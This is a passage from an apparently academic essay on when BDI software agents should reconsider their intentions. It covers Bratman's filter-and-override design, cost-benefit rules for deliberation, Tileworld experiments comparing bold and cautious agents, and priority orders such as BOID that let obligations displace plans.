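Even if Gauthier is right, his argument is not enough to justify a simple-minded agent. In the toxin puzzle, you know at midnight everything you will know in the afternoon, but the agent that planned to see a film at eight learned of its duty only at half past six. Gauthier explicitly does not rule out a reasonable change of mind when circumstances differ significantly from what a person had reasonably expected. An agent that deliberated as he recommends could therefore drink the toxin and still give up the film for its mother.

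According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier also holds that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. A simple-minded agent has no such limit and keeps its plan whenever the plan remains possible, even when a new duty has made the plan far worse than the agent expected.

The argument comes closest to supporting such an agent when the agent foresaw the duty and has already received the benefit of its intention. Suppose a friend lent it a car for the week because it sincerely intended to join her at the cinema on Friday, though it knew its mother would be expecting a visit that evening. On Gauthier's reasoning, once it has had the use of the car it should go to the film, provided that its life still goes better under the whole arrangement than if it had never made the commitment. He allows that an agent can have concerns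 that are not about itself, so its mother's disappointment can count against the arrangement, but only if the agent cares about her. Gauthier says that his essay is about rationality and not morality, and his test does not cover whether the agent was free to trade away an evening it owed to somebody else.

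## When an agent should reconsider

A simple-minded agent's intention overrides its obligations and desires unless the agent reconsiders it, but the order of priority does not determine when the agent reconsiders. Two agents with the order BIOD could therefore behave very differently on the same evening. One might reconsider its plan to go to the cinema every time the phone rings and often end up at its mother's house, while the other reconsiders only if going to the cinema becomes impossible.

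In a panel discussion with colleagues, Georgeff says that an agent should commit to its plans but reconsider them at "crucial" moments. It is hard to recognise such a moment without doing all the thinking that the plan was supposed to save.

### The filter and the override

Bratman and colleagues use an override mechanism to determine when an agent should reconsider a plan. It runs in parallel with a filter that normally keeps options that conflict with the agent's plans from reaching deliberation. The override contains a set of conditions under which such an option deserves attention anyway. If the option meets one of these conditions, the agent deliberates about both the option and the plan it conflicts with. Otherwise, the agent does not consider the option further.

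Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Picture tubes often burn out, so Rosie assumes that this one has, decides to replace it and brings a new tube. On arrival, Rosie finds that the only problem is that the contrast is too low. The design handles the option of turning up the contrast as follows.

1. The opportunity analyser, which proposes options when the agent's surroundings change, proposes turning up the contrast.
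2. The compatibility filter compares this option with the plan to fix the display by replacing the tube. The two are incompatible, so the option fails.
3. Meanwhile, the override mechanism checks the option against its conditions. One of them matches, perhaps a condition about much cheaper repairs, so the plan to replace the tube is open again.
4. Rosie deliberates, finds that turning up the contrast is far cheaper, and adopts that intention in place of the old one.

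The override only gets the option to step 4, where Rosie could still have kept the original plan. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it. For example, someone has booked a train and a hotel to see a Broadway musical, then learns that a favourite artist is playing in Washington. This may be a good reason to reconsider, but they may still decide to go to New York. If they choose the concert, they have to revise the rest of the plan too, starting with the hotel.

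The override matters for plans that would still work, which a simple-minded agent keeps even when they conflict with its obligations. If a plan becomes impossible, the agent drops it with or without the override. The agent may then deliberate, either because a larger plan now lacks a step or because it still has the desire behind the abandoned plan.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override, and bold when it does not. They use six versions of Rosie's visit to show that either response can be a mistake.

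| What Rosie discovers | Reopens the plan? | Would deliberation change it? | Worth the cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | yes | yes | yes | right to reopen |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | yes | yes | no | wasted deliberation |
| The old tube is repairable, but likely to fail again soon | yes | no | no | wasted deliberation |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | no | no | no | right to carry on |
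| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | no | yes | yes | missed improvement |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would displace important work | no | yes | no | right to carry on |

Rosie can waste time deliberating even when the result is a better plan. Comparing repair with replacement is complicated, and by the time Rosie works out that repair is slightly better, it could have replaced the tube and moved on to the next job.

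In the last row, Rosie installs the worse tube, though it would have chosen the other one if it had deliberated. Bratman and colleagues do not consider this a design fault, because deliberating and switching together would have been worse than carrying on.

Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but makes the agent more likely to miss improvements, and no setting avoids both errors. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie may do well to reconsider whenever another kind of repair is possible, although this will sometimes waste time on an old tube that is about to fail. If two kinds of tube hardly differ, Rosie may do better to ignore spares, although it will occasionally miss one worth using. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many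 missed opportunities.

### Why the test must be cheap

*Intention Reconsideration Reconsidered* (Wooldridge and Parsons, 1999) represents the choice between thinking and acting as a separate function in the agent. *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues) sets out the model and applies it to a mobile robot. The agent's internal state at any moment is l = (b, i), where b is its set of beliefs and i its set of intentions. Four functions determine what the agent does.

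- The next-state function, N, updates the beliefs in response to the environment.
- The meta-level control function, M, takes the internal state and returns either d, for "deliberate", or a, for "act".
- The deliberation function, D, takes the internal state and returns a new set of intentions.
- The action function, A, takes the internal state and returns an action.

Only D can change the agent's intentions. If M returns a, the agent keeps its current intentions, whatever N has just added to its beliefs. For example, an agent that learns at half past six that it ought to visit its mother may record this in b and still go to the cinema because M returned a.

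The robot in the example, Milou, collects potato crisps from rooms A and B in a food factory and takes them to a laboratory for testing. On its way to room A, it finds the door closed. N updates its beliefs, M returns d, and D replaces the intention to go to A with an intention to go to B first. M then returns a, and Milou sets off for B.

The agent has to run M every time it chooses between thinking and acting, but it runs D only when M returns d. If M took as much computation as D, the agent could save time by removing M and deliberating at every opportunity, but then its intentions would no longer reduce how much it deliberates. M is therefore useful only if it takes less computation than D. Cariani notes that a separate filter may also be redundant when deliberation is very simple, as Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette observed in 1990.

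An agent could instead reason carefully about whether to deliberate, but this reasoning would take time too, and the agent would need some way to decide whether it was worthwhile. Wooldridge and Parsons show how to extend their model to such higher levels of control. But extra levels do not remove the problem, because at the top level the agent must run some test without first asking whether to run it, and that test has to be quick enough to run every time.

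A test that takes little computation will sometimes be wrong. Cariani argues that if the override always predicted the outcome of deliberation correctly, the agent would not need to deliberate, since it could adopt every option that triggered the override. Bratman and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that deliberates only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change.

The designer still has to choose something for the test to measure. An obvious candidate is the overall desirability of the new option compared with that of the plan, but Cariani objects that working this out is most of what deliberation consists of. He proposes that the override look at single factors that the agent can assess at almost no cost, such as price or distance. An option triggers the override if, for at least one such factor,

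dᵢ(option) − dᵢ(plan) > τᵢ

where dᵢ measures how well something does on factor i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. In Rosie's case, a repair that is much cheaper than a new tube could trigger the override on price alone. Rosie might then reject it on finding that the repaired tube would not last, which is the sort of wrong prediction that a cheap test has to allow.

### The cost-benefit rule

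*The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, a survey by Schut and Wooldridge, traces the underlying idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who distinguished ordinary rational choice from a second type that also accounts for the resources that deliberating uses. The survey describes a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent could take, with a value of its own. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, also by Schut and Wooldridge, applies this method to BDI agents. The estimated benefit of deliberating is the value of the action it would lead to, minus the value of the action the agent would otherwise take. The agent subtracts a penalty for the time deliberating takes, and deliberates if the result is positive.

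The rule is easier to use in a simplified form. Deliberation improves the outcome only if it changes the plan. Let p be the chance that it will do so, G the average gain when it does, and C the cost of deliberating. The expected gain is p × G, so the agent should reconsider if

p × G > C, or equivalently p > C/G.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent would gain 20 units of value by changing its plan and lose 2 by deliberating. Reopening the plan is then worthwhile if the chance of changing it is above 10%. If an option has a 5% chance of changing the plan, the expected gain is 1, which is less than the loss of 2, so the agent should carry on. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain is 4, so the agent should deliberate.

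An agent that follows this rule will still make both kinds of error. If it meets a hundred options that each have a 20% chance of being an improvement, it can expect to deliberate fruitlessly about eighty of them, but it gains 400 from the other twenty and loses 200 by deliberating about all hundred. If each option has only a 5% chance and the agent ignores them all, it can expect to miss five improvements worth 100 together, but it saves 200 in deliberation.

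With the same invented numbers, the test is worthwhile only if it takes little effort. Suppose that half of the agent's options have a 5% chance of changing the plan and half have a 20% chance. An agent that always deliberates loses 1 on average for each option of the first kind and gains 2 for each of the second, an average gain of 0.5 per option. An agent that can test which kind an option is gains nothing from the first kind and 2 from the second, an average of 1 per option, minus the effort of testing. The test is therefore better than constant deliberation only if it takes less than 0.5 in effort, a quarter of what deliberating takes. If it takes more than 1, using it is worse than never reconsidering.

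Schut and Wooldridge also describe the aim less precisely, as deliberating when it will change the agent's intentions. By that standard, Rosie would be right to spend a long time discovering that repair was slightly better than replacement. Their formula gives the better answer because it subtracts the value lost by spending time on deliberation.

The gain from reconsidering should be what remains after the agent has rearranged everything that depended on the old plan, including the hotel booking in the Broadway example. What the agent gives up includes whatever else it could have done with the time. The answer may also be out of date, because even an agent that deliberates perfectly selects the intention that would have been best when it last observed the world, and the world may have changed since then (Payne, *Practical Reasoning Agents*, lecture slides, 2013).

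The agent also has to estimate the chance and the gain before it deliberates. Schut and Wooldridge assume that it already knows the probabilities governing changes in its environment, which they accept is demanding. A designer who cannot meet this assumption could estimate p and G for broad types of event and build the results into the override as fixed thresholds. These would resemble the general habits of reconsideration that, in Bratman's view, people rely on.

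### Obligations that do not trigger the override

All of Rosie's options are ways of fixing a display. An override designed for such cases checks for cheaper, quicker or more reliable ways to reach the agent's existing goals, but a new obligation is not a way to reach an existing goal.

Suppose the agent that plans to see a film has an override with three conditions: a much cheaper ticket, a much better film, and a much quicker way to get there. It then learns that it ought to visit its mother. The visit fails the filter because it conflicts with the film, and it meets none of the override's conditions. The agent therefore goes to the cinema without deliberating about the visit, however important the duty is.

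Some agent designs can delay reconsideration until it is too late to fulfil a duty. Payne's slides give a control loop for a single-minded agent that reconsiders its intentions only when it has finished its current plan or believes that its intentions are achieved or impossible. If the plan covers the whole trip to the cinema, the agent will next consider its options after the film, when it is too late to visit anyone, so allowing it to reconsider does almost nothing to help it fulfil its duty.

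Parsons and colleagues describe two possible triggers for reconsideration in the system that controls the robot Milou. One is a rise in how far Milou has satisfied its current intention, and the other is a drop in how adequate its current plan is for achieving it. Both measure progress towards what Milou already intends, so neither would change if a worker in room B needed help while the route to room A was clear.

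Cariani's test could detect an obligation if the designer included the fulfilment of duties among the factors, with its own threshold. The designer would also have to be careful about which question the agent takes each intention to answer, because the test compares a new option only with an existing intention that answers the same question. If there isn't one, the option stays filtered out. The test can compare the visit with the film if the agent treats the film as its answer to "what shall I do at eight?" But if the agent treats the film only as its answer to "which film shall I see?", the visit does not answer that question, and even a very serious duty would stay filtered out.

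The cost-benefit rule can fail in the same way if the designer leaves duties out of the gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the agent would choose the visit if it took the duty into account, and that switching would then be worth 20. The expected gain is 12, well above the cost of 2, so the agent should reconsider. But if the designer counts only progress towards the agent's own goals, and the visit serves none of them, the expected gain is zero however serious the duty is, and the agent carries on under the rule.

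Once the gain includes duties, the rule treats serious and trivial ones differently. Suppose an agent passes a drowning child on its way to lunch, a rescue would gain 1,000, and deliberating still loses 2. The agent should stop to think whenever the chance of changing its plan is above 0.2%, or one in 500. It should therefore look again at almost anything in the water that might be a child, even if it nearly always turns out to be a buoy. But if returning a borrowed dish this evening instead of tomorrow would gain only 1, the agent should not reconsider, even if it is certain it would decide to return the dish this evening, because deliberating would lose more than the change would gain.

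### Ignoring a duty and deciding against it

An agent that weighs the visit against the film and chooses the film ends up watching it, just like an agent that never weighed the two. An observer could not tell them apart by whether they phoned to apologise either, because a BOID agent can derive the duty to phone without weighing the visit.

The difference appears when the duty becomes more serious. If its mother has had a fall and needs someone with her, an agent that weighs its duties may now give up the film, but one whose override does not respond to duties still goes to the cinema.

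The two agents also need different repairs. If an agent weighs its duties and wrongly rejects one, the designer should change how much duties count in deliberation. That change would not affect an agent that never deliberates about its duties, because the fault is in its override. For a simple-minded agent, repairing the override is enough only if the agent also stops treating the film as a prior intention while it deliberates.

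An agent is not always at fault for leaving a duty unweighed. It could have an override that checks how urgent each duty is, find that the neighbour does not need the dish until the weekend, and go to the film without further thought. It has not weighed the dish against the film, but it would have stopped for a more urgent duty, unlike an agent whose override has no condition that any duty could meet.

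An agent that adjusts its own override might not correct this defect. Bratman and colleagues suggest making the override more sensitive when the agent notices that it has missed too many opportunities. But if the agent counts only missed chances to achieve its own goals, it will treat an evening when it neglected its mother and enjoyed the film as a success, and will have no reason to adjust the override.

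## Experiments on commitment in changing environments

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast its surroundings change and how long it takes to think. From 1990 onwards, researchers measured both effects by running agents in simulated worlds whose rate of change they could set. They used "bold" and "cautious" to describe an agent's fixed policy, not its response to a single option. The boldest agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, and the most cautious reconsiders before every action.

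### Tileworld

Most of these experiments use a version of the simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described in *Introducing the Tileworld*. A robot pushes tiles across the grid into holes, avoiding obstacles, and scores points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear while the robot works. The experimenter sets how often this happens and how much the holes differ in difficulty and reward.

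Tileworld is deliberately artificial so that an experimenter can double the rate of change and keep everything else the same, which would be impossible in a real setting such as an airport. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for controlling an agent's reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

The original grid was not a good place to test a filter, the mechanism that keeps options from reaching deliberation if they conflict with the agent's plans. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, a report on later experiments, Pollack explains that the robot had only one kind of top-level goal and earned the same score for a hole however it filled it. It therefore had little to deliberate about, so a filter could not save it much thought.

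### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the grid further to isolate the effect of commitment. Their agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. It always knew the present state of the whole grid, but not where or when the next holes would appear. It never had to search for information, so its main problem was deciding when to act on what it knew.

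Kinny and Georgeff's experiments varied the number of steps the world took for each step by the agent (the rate of change), the time the agent needed to form a plan, and the number of steps it carried out before planning again (the degree of boldness). They measured an agent's effectiveness by dividing the points it scored by the points available.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because most plans still worked by the time the agent finished them and replanning usually wasted time. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast, because the hole an agent was heading for had often disappeared before it arrived.

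A fully bold agent is more stubborn than a simple-minded one. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and vanishes after the agent has taken three. The bold agent does not replan until it has finished its plan, so it walks the other seven steps to an empty square. A simple-minded agent would give up its intention once it saw that the hole was gone, because its beliefs override its intentions. Some of the bold agents' losses in fast-changing worlds therefore come from a mistake that a simple-minded agent would not make, at least if it always knew the state of the grid.

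Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that kept to their plans but replanned after particular events, such as the target hole vanishing or a nearer hole appearing. These agents performed better than agents that were only bold. A simple-minded agent would ignore a nearer hole unless something made it reconsider, because its old target would still be available.

### Where the curves cross

In a later series of experiments, Schut and Wooldridge ran bold and cautious agents on a 20-by-20 grid, where agents could move diagonally and every hole was worth 10 points. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each, at rates of change between 1 and 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better at higher rates.

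Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 of the world's steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. Dividing these numbers by the rate of change gives the following figures in agent moves, which make the rate easier to interpret.

| Rate of change | Moves before a hole vanishes | Moves between new holes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 to 960 | 60 to 240 |
| 28 | about 9 to 34 | about 2 to 9 |
| 80 | 3 to 12 | about 1 to 3 |

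A trip from one edge of the grid to the other takes 19 moves. At a rate of 1, every hole outlasts any trip, and few new holes appear on the way. At the crossing point, the shortest-lived holes last about half as long as the longest trip, and several new holes may appear during that trip. At a rate of 80, a hole more than twelve moves away disappears before the agent reaches it, even if it appeared just as the agent set off.

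The cautious agent's advantage beyond the crossing point may be small. Schut and Wooldridge say that their results for bold and cautious agents match those of their own experiments from 2000. But in their summary of the earlier experiments, the bold agent was ahead with free planning, and its lead became negligible in very fast worlds rather than reversing. The two results could still look alike if the curves ran close together.

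Another odd result is that the bold agent did better in slow worlds even when planning took no time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick with a plan if the world is unlikely to change. That explains why a bold agent loses little by not replanning, but not why it gains anything. Both agents head for the nearest hole. One move changes the distance to any hole by at most one, so after a step towards the nearest hole, no other hole can be nearer. If the grid stays the same during the trip, an agent that replans at every step reaches a hole as soon as one that never replans. Something else must explain the bold agent's lead, perhaps that deliberating takes time that isn't counted as planning time.

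### How planning cost moves the crossing

When planning takes time, a bold agent spends that time once per trip, while a cautious agent spends it before every move. The table shows how many time steps each agent needs to reach a hole six moves away if the hole stays in place.

| Time steps to form a plan | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 |

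At a rate of change of 28, holes last between about 9 and 34 of these steps. If each plan takes four steps to form, the bold agent has a good chance of reaching the hole in time. The cautious agent may well notice that the hole has gone, but it will usually arrive too late because it spends most of the hole's lifetime checking.

Longer planning times should therefore move the crossing point towards faster worlds, and could remove it. Schut and Wooldridge tested planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps, and the cautious agent's performance fell most as planning time increased.

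A person deciding whether to stick with their plan for the evening faces the same difference between checking a plan and making a new one. Checking whether the cinema is still open takes only a moment, so they could do it several times on the way. But they would miss the film if they planned a whole new evening at every street corner.

### When caution never pays

In Pollack's own experiments, the curves did not cross in this way. She wanted to know whether commitment would still help in a more complex world, so her team extended Tileworld. The agent now had to refuel at a filling station, and could build stockpiles of tiles at particular places. Tiles and holes had shapes, and a tile that matched its hole earned more points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but the more it carried, the faster it burned fuel.

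Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. She ran 51 trials for each combination, for a total of 7,854. Each trial lasted 80,000 times as long as the agent took to move one square. The least committed agent always stopped what it was doing to consider a change it had perceived. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

More committed agents tended to be more effective. The advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed one grew as the environment changed faster, peaked and then declined, but never became negative. To test whether the advantage was due to chance, Pollack calculated a t statistic, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation among trials. The statistic was 1.12 at the slowest rate of change (1), 7.00 at a rate of 20 and 0.71 at the fastest rate (60). The advantage was statistically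 significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest.

The results were inconclusive in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest, scores varied widely between trials because the grid sometimes developed in a way that let the agent complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything, so neither could do much better than the other.

Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two effects that both grow with the rate of change. As more options appear, an agent saves more time by ignoring most of them. But an agent in a very fast world completes fewer of its tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. The time saved grows faster at moderate rates, but the loss from missed opportunities catches up at high rates.

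The advantage was modest, staying below about 0.11 in Pollack's plots, where the agents' effectiveness reaches about 0.65. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not help it, and making it less committed did no further harm.

Her rates of change are on a different scale from Schut and Wooldridge's, so the absence of a crossing does not contradict their figure of 28. The agents also differed in ways that favour commitment in her experiments. Deliberation in the richer world took effort, whereas the crossing at 28 appeared when planning took no time. Her committed agents also used a filter with an override that let through options that looked important enough, so even the most committed agent could abandon its plan. Together, the experiments support an agent that ignores most changes but responds to a few, rather than one that ignores them all.

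### Agents that choose when to reconsider

In all these comparisons, the designer fixes the degree of boldness before the agent starts. That is a problem if the designer does not know how fast the world will change, or if its pace varies. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an adaptive agent that decides for itself whether to carry on or deliberate. In general terms it uses the cost-benefit rule, but on the grid the rule reduces to a comparison of distances. The agent carries on if

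distance to its target < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes

where the expected number is the agent's estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. Otherwise, it deliberates. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how far away the nearest new hole might be. The more holes have appeared, the closer one of them is likely to be.

Suppose the average distance is 10 squares and the agent's target is 4 squares away. If the agent expects that two new holes have appeared, the right-hand side is 5, so it carries on. If it expects three, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so it deliberates. When it is one square from its target, it carries on unless it expects ten or more new holes. The rule makes the agent bolder as it gets closer to its goal, which seems sensible, because by then a new hole can save it very little distance.

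The agent bases its estimate on the average rate at which holes appear. Because this rate does not show when or where a particular hole has appeared, the agent may stop to deliberate when nothing useful has changed. An agent that reacts to events, like those of Kinny and Georgeff, can respond to a nearer hole at once, but this requires constant monitoring.

Schut and Wooldridge measure how committed the adaptive agent is by the share of each plan that it carries out before replanning. If a plan has n actions and the agent carries out k of them, its commitment is

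(k − 1)/(n − 1).

A cautious agent replans after one action, so it scores 0 for commitment. A bold agent finishes its plan and scores 1. An agent that replanned after five actions of a nine-action plan would score 0.5. The adaptive agent became less committed as the world changed faster.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than the bold and cautious agents at every rate of change. Schut and Wooldridge plot the comparison as curves and do not quantify the gain. As planning cost rose, its advantage over the bold agent shrank, and when a plan took four steps to form, the two were about equally effective.

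They still conclude that the adaptive agent outperforms the bold one, because it made far fewer moves for a similar score. Making fewer moves is an advantage in some applications, such as a robot that runs on a battery. But in the experiment, moves used up only time, and the effectiveness measure already reflects lost time.

The adaptive agent also replanned earlier as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so the plan is more likely to be out of date. This is true, but slow planning is also a reason to plan less often. Their general model subtracts a penalty for the time that deliberation takes, while the version for the grid compares only the two distances. An agent using the grid version therefore accounts for the extra holes that appear during a long planning period, but not for the time it would lose by planning again. This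 omission may partly explain why the adaptive agent's advantage disappeared when planning was slow.

### Intentions that rest on old information

On the simplified grid, an agent always knows whether its target is still there. In richer settings, an agent can keep a plan because it has not noticed that the reasons for the plan have changed. Wray and Laird (2003) study this problem in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, using agents built with Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents that breaks tasks into subtasks.

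One example comes from TacAir-Soar, a system whose agents fly simulated military aircraft in combat. The agents have more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten deep, and the situation changes while they are reasoning. When enemy aircraft enter the patrol area of an agent that may use deadly force, the agent counts the aircraft on each side. If the enemy has more, the agent chooses a defensive attack; otherwise, it chooses an offensive one. Suppose the agent counts one more enemy aircraft than friendly aircraft and starts a defensive attack, and then one enemy aircraft flees. The numbers are now equal, so under its rules the agent should switch to an offensive attack. But it stored the count as an assumption, and nothing automatically removes an assumption when the facts behind it change. The agent therefore continues the defensive attack, while friendly agents may be relying on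 it to have switched.

Wray and Laird prefer to change an agent's architecture rather than have a designer write a rule for every event that should make the agent discard a stored assumption. They argue that such rules take a lot of work to write and are easy to get wrong, because the designer has to foresee how each low-level subtask depends on everything above it. Their method, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, tracks the higher-level facts on which a subtask's assumptions depend and removes the subtask when one of those facts changes. The agent can then restart the subtask with current information. Based on theoretical analysis and tests, they describe the method as an efficient way to keep an agent's reasoning consistent.

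In the terms of the grid experiments, the method makes an agent selectively more cautious. The pilot reconsiders its choice of attack when a fact behind that choice changes, and otherwise carries on without recounting the aircraft every second. This suits a world where almost everything changes quickly but most changes do not matter to the task.

The problem also affects simple-minded agents. Ranking beliefs above intentions makes an agent give up an impossible plan only if its beliefs are up to date. If an agent checked the cinema's opening hours on Monday and stored the result as a fact, its intention to go on Friday conflicts with none of its beliefs, even if the cinema closed down on Wednesday. The agent will set off anyway. It would look like an over-committed agent, whose intentions override its beliefs, but changing its order of priority would not help, because it already ranks beliefs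 above intentions.

### Giving up when progress is slow

Another way to release an agent from an intention is to track how long it has been trying. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, combine beliefs, desires and intentions with a mathematical model for choosing actions when both the effects of actions and the agent's observations are uncertain. Their agent gives each goal a level of desire, which grows for as long as the goal is unsatisfied. If S is the degree to which the agent believes the goal is satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 1, then at each update

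new desire level = old desire level + 1 − S.

Over ten updates, a goal's level rises by 10 if the goal stays entirely unsatisfied, but by only 2 if it stays 80% satisfied. Roughly, the goals with the highest levels become intentions.

On its own, this rule could make the agent switch back and forth between goals as their levels overtook each other. Rens and Moodley therefore give current intentions precedence over other goals. In their example, an agent intends to watch a film and then eat a snack. Its desire to be at home grows during the film, but it cannot go home instead of getting the snack, because the snack is already an intention. If somebody steals the agent's wallet in the cinema, it will have unusual trouble getting the snack. After trying for too long, it drops that intention and can go home.

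Like a simple-minded agent, this agent keeps its intentions when new desires arise, but it can give up without believing that success is impossible. That helps when the agent is uncertain. After the theft, somebody might still lend it money, so it may never come to believe that it cannot get a snack. A time limit stops it from waiting indefinitely. Rens and Moodley conclude from simulations that their approach is feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it works better than other rules for reconsidering intentions.

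Recent work on the question has been more theoretical. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, a 2024 paper, proves theorems about how an agent should revise its beliefs and intentions when events are uncertain, and notes that researchers have studied revising intentions much less than revising beliefs. Cariani finds the existing detailed proposals for reconsideration either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. The adaptive agent's rule is an example of one that is too specific, since it refers to average distances and new holes and so does not apply to an agent deciding how to spend an evening.

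### Holes are not obligations

These experiments measure how much an agent gains by not reconsidering its intentions for a while. They do not test what a simple-minded agent does when two attitudes conflict. In Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, an agent that deliberates picks the nearest hole, even if it was already heading for another one, so its earlier intention influences it only between deliberations.

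If the agent instead still ranked its current target above every new one when it deliberated, it would choose the same hole each time until it reached the hole or the hole vanished. It would never switch to a nearer hole, so frequent deliberation would only help it notice that its target had gone. A cautious agent of this kind would lose much of the benefit of caution in fast-changing worlds.

The grid also has nothing that corresponds to a duty. All of the agent's options are ways of scoring points for itself. In Pollack's version the agent also needs fuel, but only for its own tasks, and nobody else is worse off if the agent runs out. An experimenter could represent a promise by giving one hole extra points, but the promise would then be just a larger reward. An agent that skipped the hole would lose the points, but it would not have wronged anyone or have a duty to apologise or explain.

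Averaging the score over many holes can also hide the cases that matter most. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 holes worth 10 points each, a bold agent fills 600 and a cautious agent fills 500, so the bold agent leads by 6,000 points to 5,000. If the trial also includes one emergency worth 2,000 points, which the cautious agent notices and the bold agent passes by, the cautious agent wins by 7,000 to 6,000. Schut and Wooldridge gave every hole the same value, so their results cannot show how boldness would perform in a world with rare emergencies.

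A test of simple-minded agents would need holes that the agent had promised to fill for somebody else, new promises that came due while it was busy, and a separate record of the promises it broke. If broken promises and filled holes counted toward a single score, an agent could make up for any number of broken promises by filling more holes for itself. With this design, an experimenter could vary the order of priority independently of how often the agent reconsiders its intentions.

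## Designs that let an obligation displace an intention

Suppose an agent has decided to join a friend for lunch. On the way to the café it passes a child drowning in a pond, and it will miss the lunch if it stops to help. This test case adapts an example that Pandžić and colleagues took from Horty, who based his on one by the philosopher Peter Singer. In their version the agent has promised to come, but here it has only decided to, so it has no duty to attend, except where a design makes the promise matter.

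A good design makes the agent rescue the child without making it drop its plans for every duty. Each design therefore also has to handle a trivial duty, which here is again the neighbour's dish. If the agent remembers the dish on its walk and goes back for it, it will miss the lunch too. The dish can wait until the weekend, so the agent should leave it for later.

The agent has the following rules.

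- Intention: true → lunch
- Obligations: child → help; borrowed → return

It also knows, as a fact that nothing can override, that it cannot combine the lunch with helping or with returning the dish.

When a BIOD agent sees the child, it applies its intention first and adds "lunch". This implies that it will not help, so the obligation cannot apply and the agent walks on. A BOID agent applies its obligations first, adds "help" and gives up the lunch. But it treats the dish the same way, adding "return" and turning back. Neither order reflects how much a duty matters, so moving from BIOD to BOID saves the child but also lets any duty, however trivial, cancel any plan.

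### Strong and weak intentions

*Goal Generation in the BOID Architecture*, the 2002 paper that separated stability against obligations from stability against desires, also divides intentions into strong and weak ones. Creel and colleagues use the same terms differently. The paper ranks beliefs first, followed by strong intentions, obligations, weak intentions and desires. The designer has to label each intention as strong or weak.

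This helps when plans differ in importance, but it does not help with the lunch. If a surgeon's plan to operate this afternoon is strong and her plan to see a film afterwards is weak, a duty to attend a staff meeting would cancel the film but not the operation.

| Design | Passes the child | Remembers the dish |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | goes to lunch | goes to lunch |
| BOID | helps | returns the dish |
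| Lunch is a strong intention | goes to lunch | goes to lunch |
| Lunch is a weak intention | helps | returns the dish |

The label describes the plan, so it cannot distinguish two cases that differ only in the duty. A designer could instead rank emergencies above intentions and ordinary duties below them, and the agent would then pass both tests. But a duty to sit with a parent who has had a fall fits neither group well, because it matters more than most lunch plans and less than some operations.

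### A number for each rule

If a designer keeps dividing the groups, each rule eventually has its own place in the order. Broersen and colleagues define an agent type by requiring that, for any two attitudes, every rule of one comes before every rule of the other. A designer can drop this requirement and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Suppose higher numbers go first, and the duty to help has priority 3, the lunch 2 and the duty to return the dish 1. The agent then helps the child, but it goes to lunch if the only duty it remembers is returning the dish.

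A rule-by-rule order takes the designer much more work than the four-letter order. With 30 duties and 40 plans, there are 1,200 ways for a duty to conflict with a plan. Under the four-letter order, one decision resolves all of them, whereas a rule-by-rule order requires the designer to find a suitable place for all 70 rules in a single list. The agent also forms new intentions while it runs, so the designer needs a way to rank plans that did not exist when the list was made.

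A fixed number can also be wrong for the circumstances. If a lifeguard has already reached the child, the agent can go to lunch. If the neighbour needs the dish for a dinner party tonight, the agent should probably take it back. The designer can handle the first case by adding a condition to the rule, "child and no lifeguard → help". The second case needs two rules with different numbers, one for ordinary days and one for days when the neighbour is waiting for the dish.

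### Priorities that depend on the situation

A more economical solution is to let the priorities themselves have conditions. Sadri, Stathis and Toni, in *Normative KGP Agents*, add roles, obligations and prohibitions to the KGP model, the one built around knowledge, goals and plans. Their agents keep personal goals apart from the social goals that norms give rise to. Each rule for adopting a goal has a name, and separate rules determine which named rule has priority:

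m ≻ n ← c

This means that rule m has priority over rule n if condition c holds. The designer also lists which goals are incompatible.

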